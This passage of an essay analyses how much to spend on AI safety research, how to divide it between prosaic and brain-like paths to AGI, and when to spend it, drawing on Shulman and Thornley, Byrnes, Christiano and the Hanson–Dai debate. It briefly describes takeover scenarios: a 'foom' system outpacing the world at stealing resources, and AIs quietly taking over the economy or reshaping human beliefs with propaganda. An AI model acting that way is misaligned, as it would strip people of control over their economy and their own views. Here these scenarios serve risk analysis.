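Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole list of measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This is a judgment, which they illustrate by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. On that assumption, the measures would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives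 are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that all the costs come immediately and all the benefits come after ten years, and discount the benefits by 7% a year, which still leaves $646 billion.

They add that their estimates of the risks needn't be very accurate, because "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". Byrnes applies the same reasoning to each path to AGI, but they apply it to the total risk, which is easier to be confident about. Someone can be sure that AGI is dangerous without any idea which kind will come first.

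The calculation doesn't show that the AI part of the list is worth its cost, since the other items could account for all of the benefit. On the same figures, $10 billion for AI breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AGI over a century, which is about 1% per decade if the risk is constant. The $10 billion would then have to remove about 1/650 of the decade's risk, or 1/325 if different weights on the paths to AGI halved that risk. Someone who thinks the $10 billion could remove even 1% of the risk will support the spending in both cases.

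### What funders spend now

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of philanthropic funders, gives the most detailed recent figures. Its entries add up to about $540 million in grants for AI safety in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the first figure and $1 billion of the second. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through each other. The bulletin leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

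Announcements of new money can be hard to interpret. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), about $250 million of the foundation's grants is expected to go to safety, and the pledge also covers health research and the effects of AI on jobs and children's mental health. In February 2026, the UK government said that its AI Security Institute had over £27 million for alignment research, enough for some 60 projects (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Nvidia has promised British researchers $250 million over five years, but in computing time instead of cash (The News International, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*).

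Even with all these gaps, 1% of US GDP is about 170 times the bulletin's figure for 2026. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) put the shortfall at more than a factor of 1,000. That fits the $150 million a year that Byrnes cites, but not the bulletin's more recent total. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't give an exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In slides from August 2025, he called it straightforward to justify a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, which is over 50 times the bulletin's 2026 figure.

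### Would more be right whatever the weights?

Current spending on safety research may be so low that everyone should want more of it, whichever path to AGI they expect. The total risk is the average of the risks on each path, weighted by the paths' probabilities, so it can't be lower than the risk on the safest path. If that risk is high enough to make more spending worthwhile, then more spending is worthwhile whatever the probabilities are.

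In the $100 trillion example, ten years of spending at the 2026 rate comes to $18 billion. Someone certain that AGI will be prosaic, the safest path, would estimate that the next dollar after that still prevents about $42 of expected loss, and everyone else would estimate more. In the rough version of Jones's calculation, the best budget is $34 billion a year if the risk is 1%, and it shrinks in proportion to the risk. The philanthropists' $1.8 billion a year would then be the right amount only if the total risk were about 0.05%. If companies and governments bring the total to $10 billion a year (a guess, since nobody publishes the figure), it would be the right amount at a risk of about 0.3%. People who think every path is riskier than that should want more research, even if they disagree about how likely each path is.

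The assumption most likely to be wrong is that spending more money makes AI safer. Lashkari notes that the costs of protecting people in a pandemic are well defined, but it is much less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Most of the proposals he looked at would also affect how AI develops, so safety spending is hard to separate from spending on AI development. He puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's minimum would roughly match it. The AI safety field is too small to spend $310 billion well next year, but it could still use another billion.

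In the $100 trillion example, if the total risk is 8.5%, research is worth starting if the first billion dollars removes at least 0.012% of that risk. If the total risk is 16%, the first billion has to remove only 0.006% of it. So the two people with different weights disagree by less than a factor of two about how well research must work, while estimates of how well it does work could easily differ by a factor of 100. But the weights matter a great deal if *k* is 100 times smaller than in the table, because the best budget is then zero for the person who puts the risk at 8.5% and $4.7 trillion for the person who puts it at 16%. The second budget is so large because research that is barely worth doing removes risk slowly, so it takes a lot of spending to reduce the risk much.

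*k* could also be negative. If safety research mostly helped companies build more dangerous systems sooner, every extra dollar would do harm, and changing the weights wouldn't help unless it shifted the risk to a path where the research worked.

### Compared with what else?

Shulman and Thornley compare their programme with transport and environmental regulation, on which the US already spends millions of dollars for each life saved. The comparison is fair for a government that pays for such regulation, but a donor who can give anywhere has much better options than such regulation.

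If a donor can save a life in a poor country for $5,000 (an invented figure), $10 billion saves two million people. To save as many on average by preventing a catastrophe that kills 5 billion, the same money would have to lower its probability by 1 in 2,500. That is about 26 times the reduction in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, even though theirs counts only American lives and this one counts lives everywhere.

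If the risk from AI this decade is 1%, the donor's $10 billion would have to remove 4% of that risk to be worth spending. If the risk is 0.5%, it would have to remove 8%. Someone who thinks the money could remove about 6% should fund the research in the first case but not in the second. A disagreement about the weights could therefore change a donor's decision without changing a government's.

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion, but looks at how much governments are willing to spend to prevent a different kind of extinction, an asteroid strike. She estimates that US spending on asteroid defence makes sense only if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value she takes from Jones. One explanation is free-riding. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone, so other countries have little reason to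 pay, and the same is true of a country that makes AGI safe.

Chevalier also considers that people may really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. If so, *V* should be lower. Cutting *V* to a tenth in the $100 trillion example lowers the budgets to $214 billion for the first person and $277 billion for the second. The gap is still $63 billion, but that is now a larger share of the total.

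### Small chances of enormous losses

One objection is that this reasoning lets a tiny probability justify almost any expense if the possible loss is big enough. Shulman and Thornley make a similar complaint about one argument for longtermism, the view that humanity should do much more to protect its long-term future. The argument implies that if losing all future generations is an overwhelming moral loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction. They think that this "overshoots", and that no democracy would accept it.

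The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is a billion trillion dollars, the total risk is 8.5%, and each billion dollars of research removes only a millionth of the risk. The first dollar still passes the test easily, and the best budget is about $11,000 trillion, roughly a hundred times what the whole world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley avoid this by counting mainly the deaths of people alive today, which limits *V*. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, and a budget based on that loss couldn't reasonably exceed it.

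The worry about tiny probabilities applies to the difference that a given sum of money makes, such as the 1 in 65,000 at which $10 billion breaks even, and not to Ord's 10% risk over a century. If governments ignored effects that small, they would have to give up asteroid defence too. Chevalier cites a chance of about 1 in 700,000 a year of an asteroid impact that could cause civilisation to collapse, and the US has spent up to $2 billion in a decade on that threat and on smaller asteroids. In a 2023 survey she mentions, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do this work.

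A rule of ignoring small probabilities can also give different answers depending on how finely someone divides up the paths. Suppose a funder ignores any risk below 1%, and each of three paths contributes 0.8% to the total. If she considers each path separately, all three fall below the cut-off and she funds nothing, even though the total risk is 2.4%. She should apply such a rule to the total instead. The probabilities of the paths could then matter only by moving the total across the 1% line.

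## Do the probabilities decide how the research is divided?

The two funders in the earlier example each hired 100 researchers and divided them among the paths in proportion to the probabilities they gave. They could instead have put everyone on the most likely path, or the same number on each. The best division depends largely on how fast returns diminish, meaning how much less each added researcher on a path achieves than the one before.

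### When shares should match probabilities

Take a fixed budget *B*, and suppose that all research is path-specific and that making AGI safe is worth the same on every path. Path *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and gets a share *x*ᵢ of the money. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the spending on a path adds the same benefit, and the expected benefit of the whole budget is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*x*ᵢ*B*) = ln *B* + Σ *p*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ,

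where Σ means adding up over all the paths. The division affects only the last term. Under the best division, moving a dollar from one path to another can't help, so an extra dollar must be worth the same everywhere. Its expected value on path *i* is proportional to *p*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. That ratio is the same for every path only if the shares are proportional to the probabilities, and since both add up to one, *x*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ. On these assumptions, the two funders were right to match their hiring to their probabilities.

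Now suppose that the evidence supports the probabilities *p*, but a planner uses *q* instead. Her expected benefit falls short of the best by

*L* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ − Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

Multiplying a budget by e^(−*L*) lowers ln *B* by *L*, so her mistake does as much harm as cutting the budget by a fraction 1 − e^(−*L*). The table shows that fraction for several divisions when the right probabilities are 60% for prosaic AGI, 30% for brain-like AGI and 10% for anything else.

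| Shares used (prosaic, brain-like, other) | Loss *L* | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | 0.023 | 2% |
| One third each | 0.201 | 18% |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.314 | 27% |
| 99%, 0.9%, 0.1% | 1.212 | 70% |

Rough probabilities are good enough here. Close to the right answer, the loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. If the $1.8 billion that philanthropists expect to grant this year all went to research, the 2% loss would be about $40 million and the 27% loss about $485 million. The people who incur the larger loss agree that prosaic AGI is the most likely path, but they are overconfident.

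This supports part of Byrnes's view, that it isn't worth arguing for long about whether prosaic AGI has a probability of 50% or 60%. But following "research all three" costs 18% of the budget if it means equal shares, and more if it means a token programme for each neglected path.

### Unequal stakes

The paths probably aren't equally dangerous. Let *v*ᵢ be the value of each doubling of research if AGI arrives by path *i*. The best shares are then proportional to *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. In the earlier budget example, the risks were 5% for prosaic AGI, 20% for brain-like AGI and 10% for anything else. If a doubling removes the same fraction of the risk on each path, the best shares are proportional to 0.6 × 5 = 3, 0.3 × 20 = 6 and 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives 30%, 60% and 10%, so brain-like AGI should get twice as much money as prosaic AGI even though it is half as likely.

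Tractability can also change the best shares, but only if it affects how much progress each doubling of the work makes. If a dollar buys twice as much work on LLMs as on other systems, the benefit on that path becomes ln(2*x*ᵢ*B*), which is ln 2 more than before however the money is divided, so the best shares stay the same. But suppose a doubling of research on brain-like AGI removes only half as large a fraction of the risk as a doubling elsewhere. The products become 3, 3 and 1, and the best shares become 43%, 43% and 14%. Even 14% seems too high for "other", since undiscovered algorithms are so hard to study. If a doubling there achieves a tenth as much, its share drops to about 2%.

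Doubling the estimated risk of a path changes its share of research funding as much as doubling its probability does. So people who want to divide the funding well should put about as much effort into comparing how dangerous the paths are as into forecasting which one comes first.

### When everything should go to one path

Under constant returns, the thousandth researcher on a path achieves as much as the first. The expected benefit is then proportional to Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and it is highest when the whole budget goes to the most likely path. When the top two paths are almost equally likely, a small change in the forecast can reverse the decision, but choosing the wrong path loses little. If there are only two paths, at 51% and 49%, a two-point change moves the whole budget to the other path, but a planner who picks the wrong one loses only 2/51, or about 4%, of the benefit. At 60%, 30% and 10%,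 picking brain-like AGI (30%) instead of prosaic AGI (60%) would lose half of it.

With square-root returns, which lie between logarithmic and constant returns, quadrupling the money on a path doubles the benefit. The best shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. A planner who instead divided her budget 60%, 30% and 10% would lose the equivalent of about 5% of it, compared with 23% under constant returns.

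In the earlier budget calculation, each billion dollars removes about 1% of the remaining risk, so the exponential curve is nearly straight at first. If prosaic AGI is twice as likely as brain-like AGI and equally dangerous, all the money should go to prosaic AGI until it has received about $69 billion (ln 2/0.01) more than brain-like AGI. That would take nearly 40 years at $1.8 billion a year. With the unequal risks above, the first $69 billion would go to brain-like AGI instead.

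Neither the logarithmic nor the exponential curve suits a very small field. On the exponential curve, the first few researchers are hardly more useful than the next thousand, even though they can choose the easiest problems. The logarithmic curve makes it infinitely bad for a path to have no research, so a planner using it would assign some research to every path, however unlikely. Nobody has measured the true curve. If it lies between these two, the most likely or most dangerous path should get more than its proportional share, and the others should still get some research.

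### Christiano's case for prosaic AGI

In 2016, Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, though he claimed only a reasonable chance, over 10%, that people would build it. A 10% path wouldn't usually get the largest share of research, so he needed reasons other than its probability.

His main reason was that work could start at once and researchers had little to gain by waiting. They could already write reinforcement-learning code that might become superhuman with enough computing power and adjustment. They had no comparable code for an AI that would pursue human values, and he didn't expect them to learn how to write it just by building more powerful systems. He thought that having the finished AGI might make researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't show them what to do if they had no idea how to proceed.

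The formula for unequal stakes shows that an unlikely path can deserve most of the budget if research on it is more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prosaic AGI has a probability of 10% and unknown designs share the other 90%, but that doubling research on the unknown designs achieves a twentieth as much as doubling research on prosaic AGI. Multiplying each probability by the relative effectiveness of research gives 0.1 for prosaic AGI and 0.045 for unknown designs, so prosaic AGI should get 69% of the budget.

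Christiano also thought that much of the research on prosaic AGI would apply to other designs. He thought research matters more if AGI comes early, and that early AGI is most likely to be prosaic.

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it's very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible one. He also expected the research to be valuable even if it failed. If MIRI was right, people needed to know, because they couldn't count on catching up on alignment after building AGI and would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe. Proof that alignment was infeasible might also persuade AI developers to try another approach.

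His case has held up well. Few people would now give prosaic AGI as little as 10%, and safety researchers can run experiments on systems far more capable than any he had. But his reasons only support making prosaic AGI the largest focus, which could mean 40% of researchers rather than 99%. One of those reasons, that other designs were too vague to study, is also weaker for brain-like AGI because, as Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1*, researchers can study brains now.

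### How much would it help to know?

Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details of the design. Suppose each possible design needs completely different safety research, and researchers spend all their time on the most likely one. If its probability is *p*, then on average a fraction *p* of their work will be useful. Knowing the design in advance would let them make all of their work useful, so they would be at most 1/*p* times as productive, and less than that if work on one design also helps with others.

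If researchers work only on a design that has a 60% chance of being the right one, a perfect forecast would make them at most 1.67 times as productive. At 90%, it would make them at most 11% more productive. With ten equally likely designs, it could make them ten times as productive. Christiano thought that someone in 1990, if forced to describe concretely how an AGI might work, could have put 10% to 20% on what he calls prosaic AGI. A safety researcher who then worked only on prosaic AGI would have been, on average, at most five to ten times less productive than one who knew the answer.

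The limit applies to average progress. If all the work goes into the most likely design and that design turns out to be the wrong one, the work is wasted, which is bad for anyone who needs the right research to exist when AGI arrives. Dividing the time equally among three designs ensures that some of the right research exists by then, but the work on each design takes three times as long.

The limit is also calculated as if every hour of useful work were worth the same. If returns are logarithmic, a perfect forecast is worth more, because without one researchers have to divide their work among all the paths. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, knowing the path raises the benefit by −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ = 0.898. Getting the same increase without the forecast would take a budget e^0.898, or 2.45, times as large.

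Suppose an imperfect forecasting study is equally likely to move the probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to either 80%, 15% and 5% or 40%, 45% and 15%. Under logarithmic returns, planners should be willing to pay up to 8% of the budget for it. Under constant returns, they should pay up to 4%, because the second result would lead them to switch to research on brain-like AGI. A study that could only move the probability of prosaic AGI to 70% or 50% would be worth about 2% of the budget under logarithmic returns. It would be worth nothing under constant returns, because prosaic AGI would remain the most likely path either way.

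So forecasts of the path are most valuable when people are very unsure and a result could change their estimates a lot. 8% of $1.8 billion is about $150 million, which would pay for a lot of forecasting. It's less clear that any study could shift people's estimates by 20 points, given how differently they have interpreted the past year's progress in LLMs.

### Who works on what

Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. He includes nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the government AI institutes in that group. As a quick check, he opened the Alignment Forum and had to scroll through 20 posts to find one that wasn't about today's LLMs or based on the assumption that they would scale to superintelligence.

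If only 80% of posts had been like that, the chance of seeing 20 in a row would have been about 1%, so the check is decent evidence about the forum that day. It is weaker evidence of what people believe, if Byrnes is right that some of them have broader doubts than their work suggests.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in other roles, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A commenter on the analysis thought this was probably a significant undercount because dozens of organisations were missing.

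The best breakdown by subject is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which estimates how many full-time researchers work on each agenda. The table gives some of these estimates. Its last column is a rough judgment based on how each agenda is meant to help.

| Research agenda | Full-time researchers | Most useful if AGI is |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model's behaviour through further training | over 500 | an LLM |
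| Reverse-engineering a network's internal workings | 100–200 | an LLM, perhaps others |
| Filters, monitors and other safeguards for models in use | over 100 | an LLM |
| Safer reinforcement learning | 20–70 | any system that learns from reward |
| Theory and tools for aligning several AIs | 20–25 | a patchwork |
| Methods that don't depend on today's computing hardware | 1–10 | on a very different substrate |
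| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | brain-like |

These numbers are rough. Arb Research's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects, and describe the figure of 500 as true "in some sense". A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* complained that the entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, listed papers whose titles didn't exist. The agendas may also share staff. The total is clearly larger than 600, so the two counts must define the field differently.

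Even so, such errors can't explain a ratio of at least 100 to 1 between the first row and the last. One to five people out of 600 is 0.2% to 0.8%, which fits Byrnes's estimate that technical work unrelated to LLMs gets well under 1% of the funding. The fairest correction would be to count some of the work on reinforcement learning, since a brain-like AGI would learn from reward. Arb Research lists Byrnes under that agenda too. Counting all of it would raise the number for brain-like AGI to between 21 and 75 people.

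### Why Google DeepMind plans for the current paradigm

The division partly reflects decisions by large organisations, and Google DeepMind has explained its own. In *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, an online summary of its April 2025 safety plan, the company says it expects developers to keep scaling up computing power and data, relying on learning and search, and finding more efficient algorithms. It cites the long-run record of AI progress as evidence.

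That record also includes the paradigm's sudden rise. Byrnes notes that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, and that it took only five years to get from a world without LLMs to GPT-4. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a review of the plan, calls its defence of this assumption strong and convincing, but argues that the company should be less certain of the assumption.

The practical reasons are better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so it favors safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. It acknowledges that other approaches might offer more general theoretical guarantees, but it's unclear whether those would be ready in time. The paper also gives priority to risks where researchers can foresee how an AI might acquire the necessary abilities, and leaves more speculative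 risks for later.

These reasons would persuade even someone who gave the current paradigm only a 40% chance of leading to AGI, as long as the alternatives were further off or harder to work on. So we can't infer from the company's research that it is nearly certain which path will lead to AGI.

Another problem is that the assumption covers more kinds of AI than the safety measures do. A brain-like AGI that learned from reward and searched for good plans might count as part of the same paradigm, at least if it needed a lot of computing power. But the plan focuses on foundation models, the class of large trained networks that includes LLMs. So the paradigm could continue, as Google DeepMind assumes, and many of its safety measures could still fail to work on the resulting AGI.

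### How far off is the division?

The next table uses the loss formula to give a rough idea of the loss from the imbalance. It shows the equivalent budget cut for three opinions about LLMs. For simplicity, it divides AGI into two categories, LLMs and everything else, and assumes equal stakes and logarithmic returns. In the last column, a tenth of the value of LLM safety research carries over to the other category.

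| Probability that AGI comes from LLMs | 95% of research on LLMs | 99% on LLMs | 99% on LLMs, a tenth carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 13% | 0% |
| 70% | 28% | 54% | 13% |
| 50% | 56% | 80% | 38% |

Someone who puts the probability at 90% has little reason to object to the present division, and no reason if a tenth carries over. Someone who puts it at 50% should think the division a serious mistake in every column. So the probabilities matter much more to how the research is divided than to whether each path should be researched at all. The amount of carry-over matters about as much as the probabilities. For someone at 70%, it makes the difference between wasting half the budget and wasting an eighth.

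If brain-like AGI is more dangerous than an LLM, as Byrnes believes, the stakes are higher on that path. If they are twice as high on all the non-LLM paths, someone who thinks there is an 82% chance that LLMs lead to AGI should want about the same division of research as someone who puts the chance at 70% and thinks the stakes are equal.

### Choosing when others have already chosen

These shares apply to the field as a whole. A single researcher or small funder shouldn't divide their time or money in the same proportions, because the benefit of their contribution also depends on how many people already work on each path. If *n* people work on a path with probability *p*, one more adds an expected benefit proportional to *p*/*n*.

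Suppose the field has 600 technical researchers, with 595 working on LLMs and 5 on brain-like AGI, and that these are the only two paths. Someone who gives brain-like AGI a 30% chance should value the next researcher there at 0.3/5 and the next LLM researcher at 0.7/595, a ratio of 51 to 1. Brain-like AGI would be the better choice for anyone who gives it more than a 5/600 chance, or 0.8%, so in this case the exact probability hardly matters, as Byrnes says.

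But that result assumes that no LLM safety research carries over to brain-like AGI. If a tenth of it does, those 595 people do as much for brain-like AGI as 59.5 specialists would, and the path is much less neglected. For someone who gives that path a 30% chance, the next specialist in brain-like AGI is then worth only 2.8 times as much as the next LLM researcher, and the break-even probability rises from 0.8% to about 11%. Byrnes estimates that many alignment researchers put the probability somewhere above 10%, so the choice may depend on their exact probability.

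A researcher's skills can easily outweigh a factor of 2.8. Someone with five years of experience in LLM interpretability might take years to become useful in neuroscience, and someone trained in neuroscience would have the same problem in reverse. So two people who agree on every probability may be right to work on different paths.

Access to systems also matters. Staff at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI can experiment on models that nobody else can examine, so they lose a lot if they stop working on LLMs. Christiano's guess that having the AGI itself could make researchers several times more efficient gives some idea of how much direct access might help. An outsider loses less by choosing brain-like AGI, because no company has one to study and the literature on the brain is available to everybody. But there is no machine on which to test ideas about brain-like AGI, so a mistaken theory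 could last a long time.

Small funders have fewer constraints than researchers, who may need retraining to change fields. Going by the older tally that Byrnes cites, a grant of $1 million would raise funding for LLM safety and governance by less than 1%, but funding for technical work unrelated to LLMs by at least two-thirds. A small funder who split the grant in the proportions that would be ideal for the whole field would send most of it to where it made the least difference. Small funders still have to find someone worth funding, though. Arb Research names only Byrnes as working on brain-like AGI safety, so a large number of newcomers would have hardly anyone to supervise them.

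A division of labour can also make people look more certain than they are. The first funder gave prosaic AGI 80%, brain-like AGI 15% and other paths 5%, while the second gave them 20%, 60% and 20%. If each takes account of the other's hiring, the first puts all 100 of her researchers on prosaic AGI, and the second puts 75 on brain-like AGI and 25 on other paths. In this example, the totals for each path are the same as when each funder divided researchers according to their own probabilities. An observer might conclude that the first funder was sure about prosaic AGI, although she gives a 20% chance to something else.

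This could explain why one laboratory, or one doubtful researcher, works only on LLMs, but not why nearly the whole field does, if many of its members give other paths to AGI a 50% chance. Each of them may be assuming that somebody else is covering those paths, but about five people are covering brain-like AGI.

If more researchers moved to brain-like AGI, the probabilities would soon matter again. If a tenth of LLM research carries over and the total stays at 600 researchers, someone who gives brain-like AGI a 30% chance would want about 133 of them working on it, while someone who gives it a 15% chance would want about 33. Both would want the next 28 people to switch, but they would disagree about the 100 after that.

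## Does the likely path decide whether to work now or wait?

Funders can save money for AGI safety research until next year, when researchers should know more about the systems they want to make safe. So people who agree that the research is worth doing can still disagree about when to do it.

Robin Hanson argued for waiting in 2017 by comparing AI with organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter, yet people mostly keep them under control through law, competition, social norms and politics. Nobody has to approve an organisation's every action or understand its motives in detail. Its owners have good reasons to stop it going wrong, so outsiders can largely leave its internal management to them. Hanson expected the same to hold for AI that improves gradually. He thought a company building an AI should worry about losing control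 of it, but he saw little reason for others to worry decades or centuries ahead.

He made an exception for foom. In that scenario, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI's design, and the improved AI helps the team find several more. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or innovating. Law and competition couldn't restrain it, so safety would depend on the design it started with. Someone can expect machines to become far smarter than people soon without believing in foom, which also requires one team to leave every other team and its AIs behind. Hanson thought foom unlikely, and concluded that AI-risk work now could be worth much less to society than many people supposed.

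Under Hanson's argument, when to work on safety depends on the likely path to AGI. Several competing companies have improved LLMs over many releases, whereas Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence with very little further research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of foom is 2% if AGI is prosaic and 40% if it is brain-like. Someone who thinks prosaic AGI is 80% likely and brain-like AGI 20% likely would put the chance of foom at 9.6%. Someone with the opposite weights would put it at 32.4% and, by Hanson's reasoning, would have over three times as much reason to act early.

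### The case for saving the money

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that people usually do useful work on a problem once they have a concrete design to study. He argued that people in the year 1000 couldn't have done much about nuclear war or social media addiction, and that building a research field to try would have been absurd. He thought a field was worth building only shortly before people needed it, and he put human-level AI at least a century away.

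A long average wait for AGI isn't enough reason to delay safety research, because AGI could still arrive early. Hanson argued that the chance of an early arrival depends on how "lumpy" progress is. If AGI depends on a single discovery and the average wait is 200 years, the chance is about half a percent every year, which Hanson called "pretty high". That adds up to about 5% over a decade. If AGI depends on thousands of small advances, it might take 200 years give or take 10%, and the chance of seeing it in the next decade is practically zero. He thought most innovation came from many small advances. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800.

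The benefit of saving can be large. Suppose a funder invests a dollar at 5% a year, so that it grows to $1.63 in ten years, and researchers by then know enough to achieve twice as much per dollar. The saved dollar will do as much good as $3.26 would today if AGI hasn't arrived, and none if it has. Saving is then the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than a 31% chance that AGI will take longer than ten years, including some people who think it will probably come sooner.

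### Urgency without foom

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital money, answered Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, drafted in August 2017 and published later. His reasons apply even if many AIs advance together and none takes over.

He doubted that people's property rights would survive once AIs became much more capable than people. He also expected alignment to make an AI much more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level AIs weren't aligned, aligned ones might never catch up. AIs could come to control most of the economy slowly by their standards but quickly by ours. A superintelligent AI might also use propaganda or persuasive philosophy to change what people believe and want, so even someone whose property was legally safe would need an aligned AI to protect their mind.

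These are reasons to think that gradual AI could turn out badly, but not all of them are reasons to start early. If a disaster unfolds over 20 years, people may be able to work on it for most of that time. The claim about catching up matters most for timing, because it implies that the work has to be done before companies start using unaligned human-level AI, rather than before the disaster. A commenter objected that nobody wants an AI they can't control, so developers will solve the problem of control as part of their normal work. The same commenter accepted that giving an AI the right values is a different and probably much harder problem.

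### Can later money replace earlier years?

Hanson replied to Dai that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, rather than the time they take. If that's right, a large effort after the first clear warning can make up for a slow start.

Other commenters compared alignment to discovering general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have been fifty times as fast. One commenter suggested, from experience with software, that output equals the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, 100 people working for two years produce a fifth as much as ten people working for 20 years, although both groups put in 200 person-years. Matching the smaller group's output in two years would take ten billion people, which is more than the world's population.

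The formula describes people working on one project. If the problem needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make, as public-key encryption did, 100 independent teams working for two years have about the same chance of making it as ten teams working for 20. Hanson's view fits that kind of problem better. It probably also fits tests of many training methods on an existing LLM, which different teams can run at the same time. It is a worse fit for research on how the brain produces kindness, because each experiment depends on the results of the last one.

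Dai also pointed out that advice to save makes sense only for funders. A researcher who does something else for ten years doesn't increase the number of researchers available afterwards. Even a funder may gain little, because the field lacks talented people more than it lacks money, and other people will spend much more once the danger is obvious. If safety spending is ten times as high in ten years, and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion, the saved dollar in the example will be worth 33 cents instead of $3.26, even if AGI is certain to take longer than ten years. So the decision to save may depend more on what other people will spend later than on when AGI will arrive.

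Dai also thought that the safest approaches to alignment might require answers to hard philosophical questions, which could take a century to find. If so, a clear ten-year warning would come far too late. Hanson doubted that the answers would help much. He agreed that a few people should keep track of AI and tell everyone else if it was getting close, but said that others were asking for much more. He thought that "AGI isn't remotely close", and offered to bet against a forecast that gave a 15% chance of human labour being obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Dai didn't defend those numbers, and admitted that he knew of no really good argument that AGI was coming soon.

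### What happened to Hanson's century

Hanson's bet is still open, since even the ten-year period hasn't ended. But his premise that AGI was remote now looks much weaker. He told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised to hear anyone with broad experience of AI say "We're almost there". The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now say roughly that, though they have a commercial incentive to say it.

He seems to have been more right about how smooth progress would be than about how far it would go. METR's time horizons have risen fairly steadily, as someone who expected small steps might have predicted. But they double every four months or so, and at that rate small steps can add up to a large change in a few years.

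Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have swung back and forth. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes how people came to expect it sooner after ChatGPT, then later, then sooner again. Everyone it followed who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still lists running a business as something AI struggles with, and gives four reasons why AGI could be a long way off. These shifts all happened in about the time it takes to train one new researcher, so a funder who started and stopped programmes with each shift would finish very few.

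Hanson has mostly stopped basing his case on AGI being far away. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the world economy to start growing far faster "sometime in the next few centuries". Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson gives less than a 1% chance to a fast AI takeoff that ends the world. In *this time is always different*, a 2026 post, Hanson opposes a pause in AI development and describes AIs as our descendants, whom we should expect to differ from us and to win conflicts with us. He would insure workers against losing their jobs and use legal liability to modestly deter the worst outcomes. When a reader remarked that Hanson used to think AGI was decades if not centuries away and seemed to have changed his mind, he answered that he had said nothing about timescales.

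If someone is content for AIs to inherit the world, better forecasts won't persuade them to fund alignment, because that part of the disagreement is about values.

Hanson still thinks that most of what people learn about AI comes from experience with it. In 2019, this was his reason to wait for concrete systems. That reason no longer applies to LLMs, which researchers can now study every day. A funder who followed his 2019 advice would now pay for LLM safety research but keep saving the money for safety research on brain-like AGI, which nobody can test yet.

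### Will people notice in time?

Dileep George, whom Byrnes would like to recruit to safety work, holds a view similar to Hanson's. He expects AGI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt.

Byrnes replied that gradual progress doesn't help if nobody is watching it. George thinks he is laying the foundations of AGI now, yet only a tiny fraction of researchers follow his work, and no politicians do. Byrnes expects this to continue until a new algorithm clearly beats LLMs, for example at using language or controlling robots. People would then have only until the algorithm became dangerous to adapt. He guesses that this might be a couple of years, but it could be no time at all, because the chips and software that companies built for LLMs would be ready for the new algorithm immediately. He thinks training such an AGI from scratch to the level of a competent adult would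 take months.

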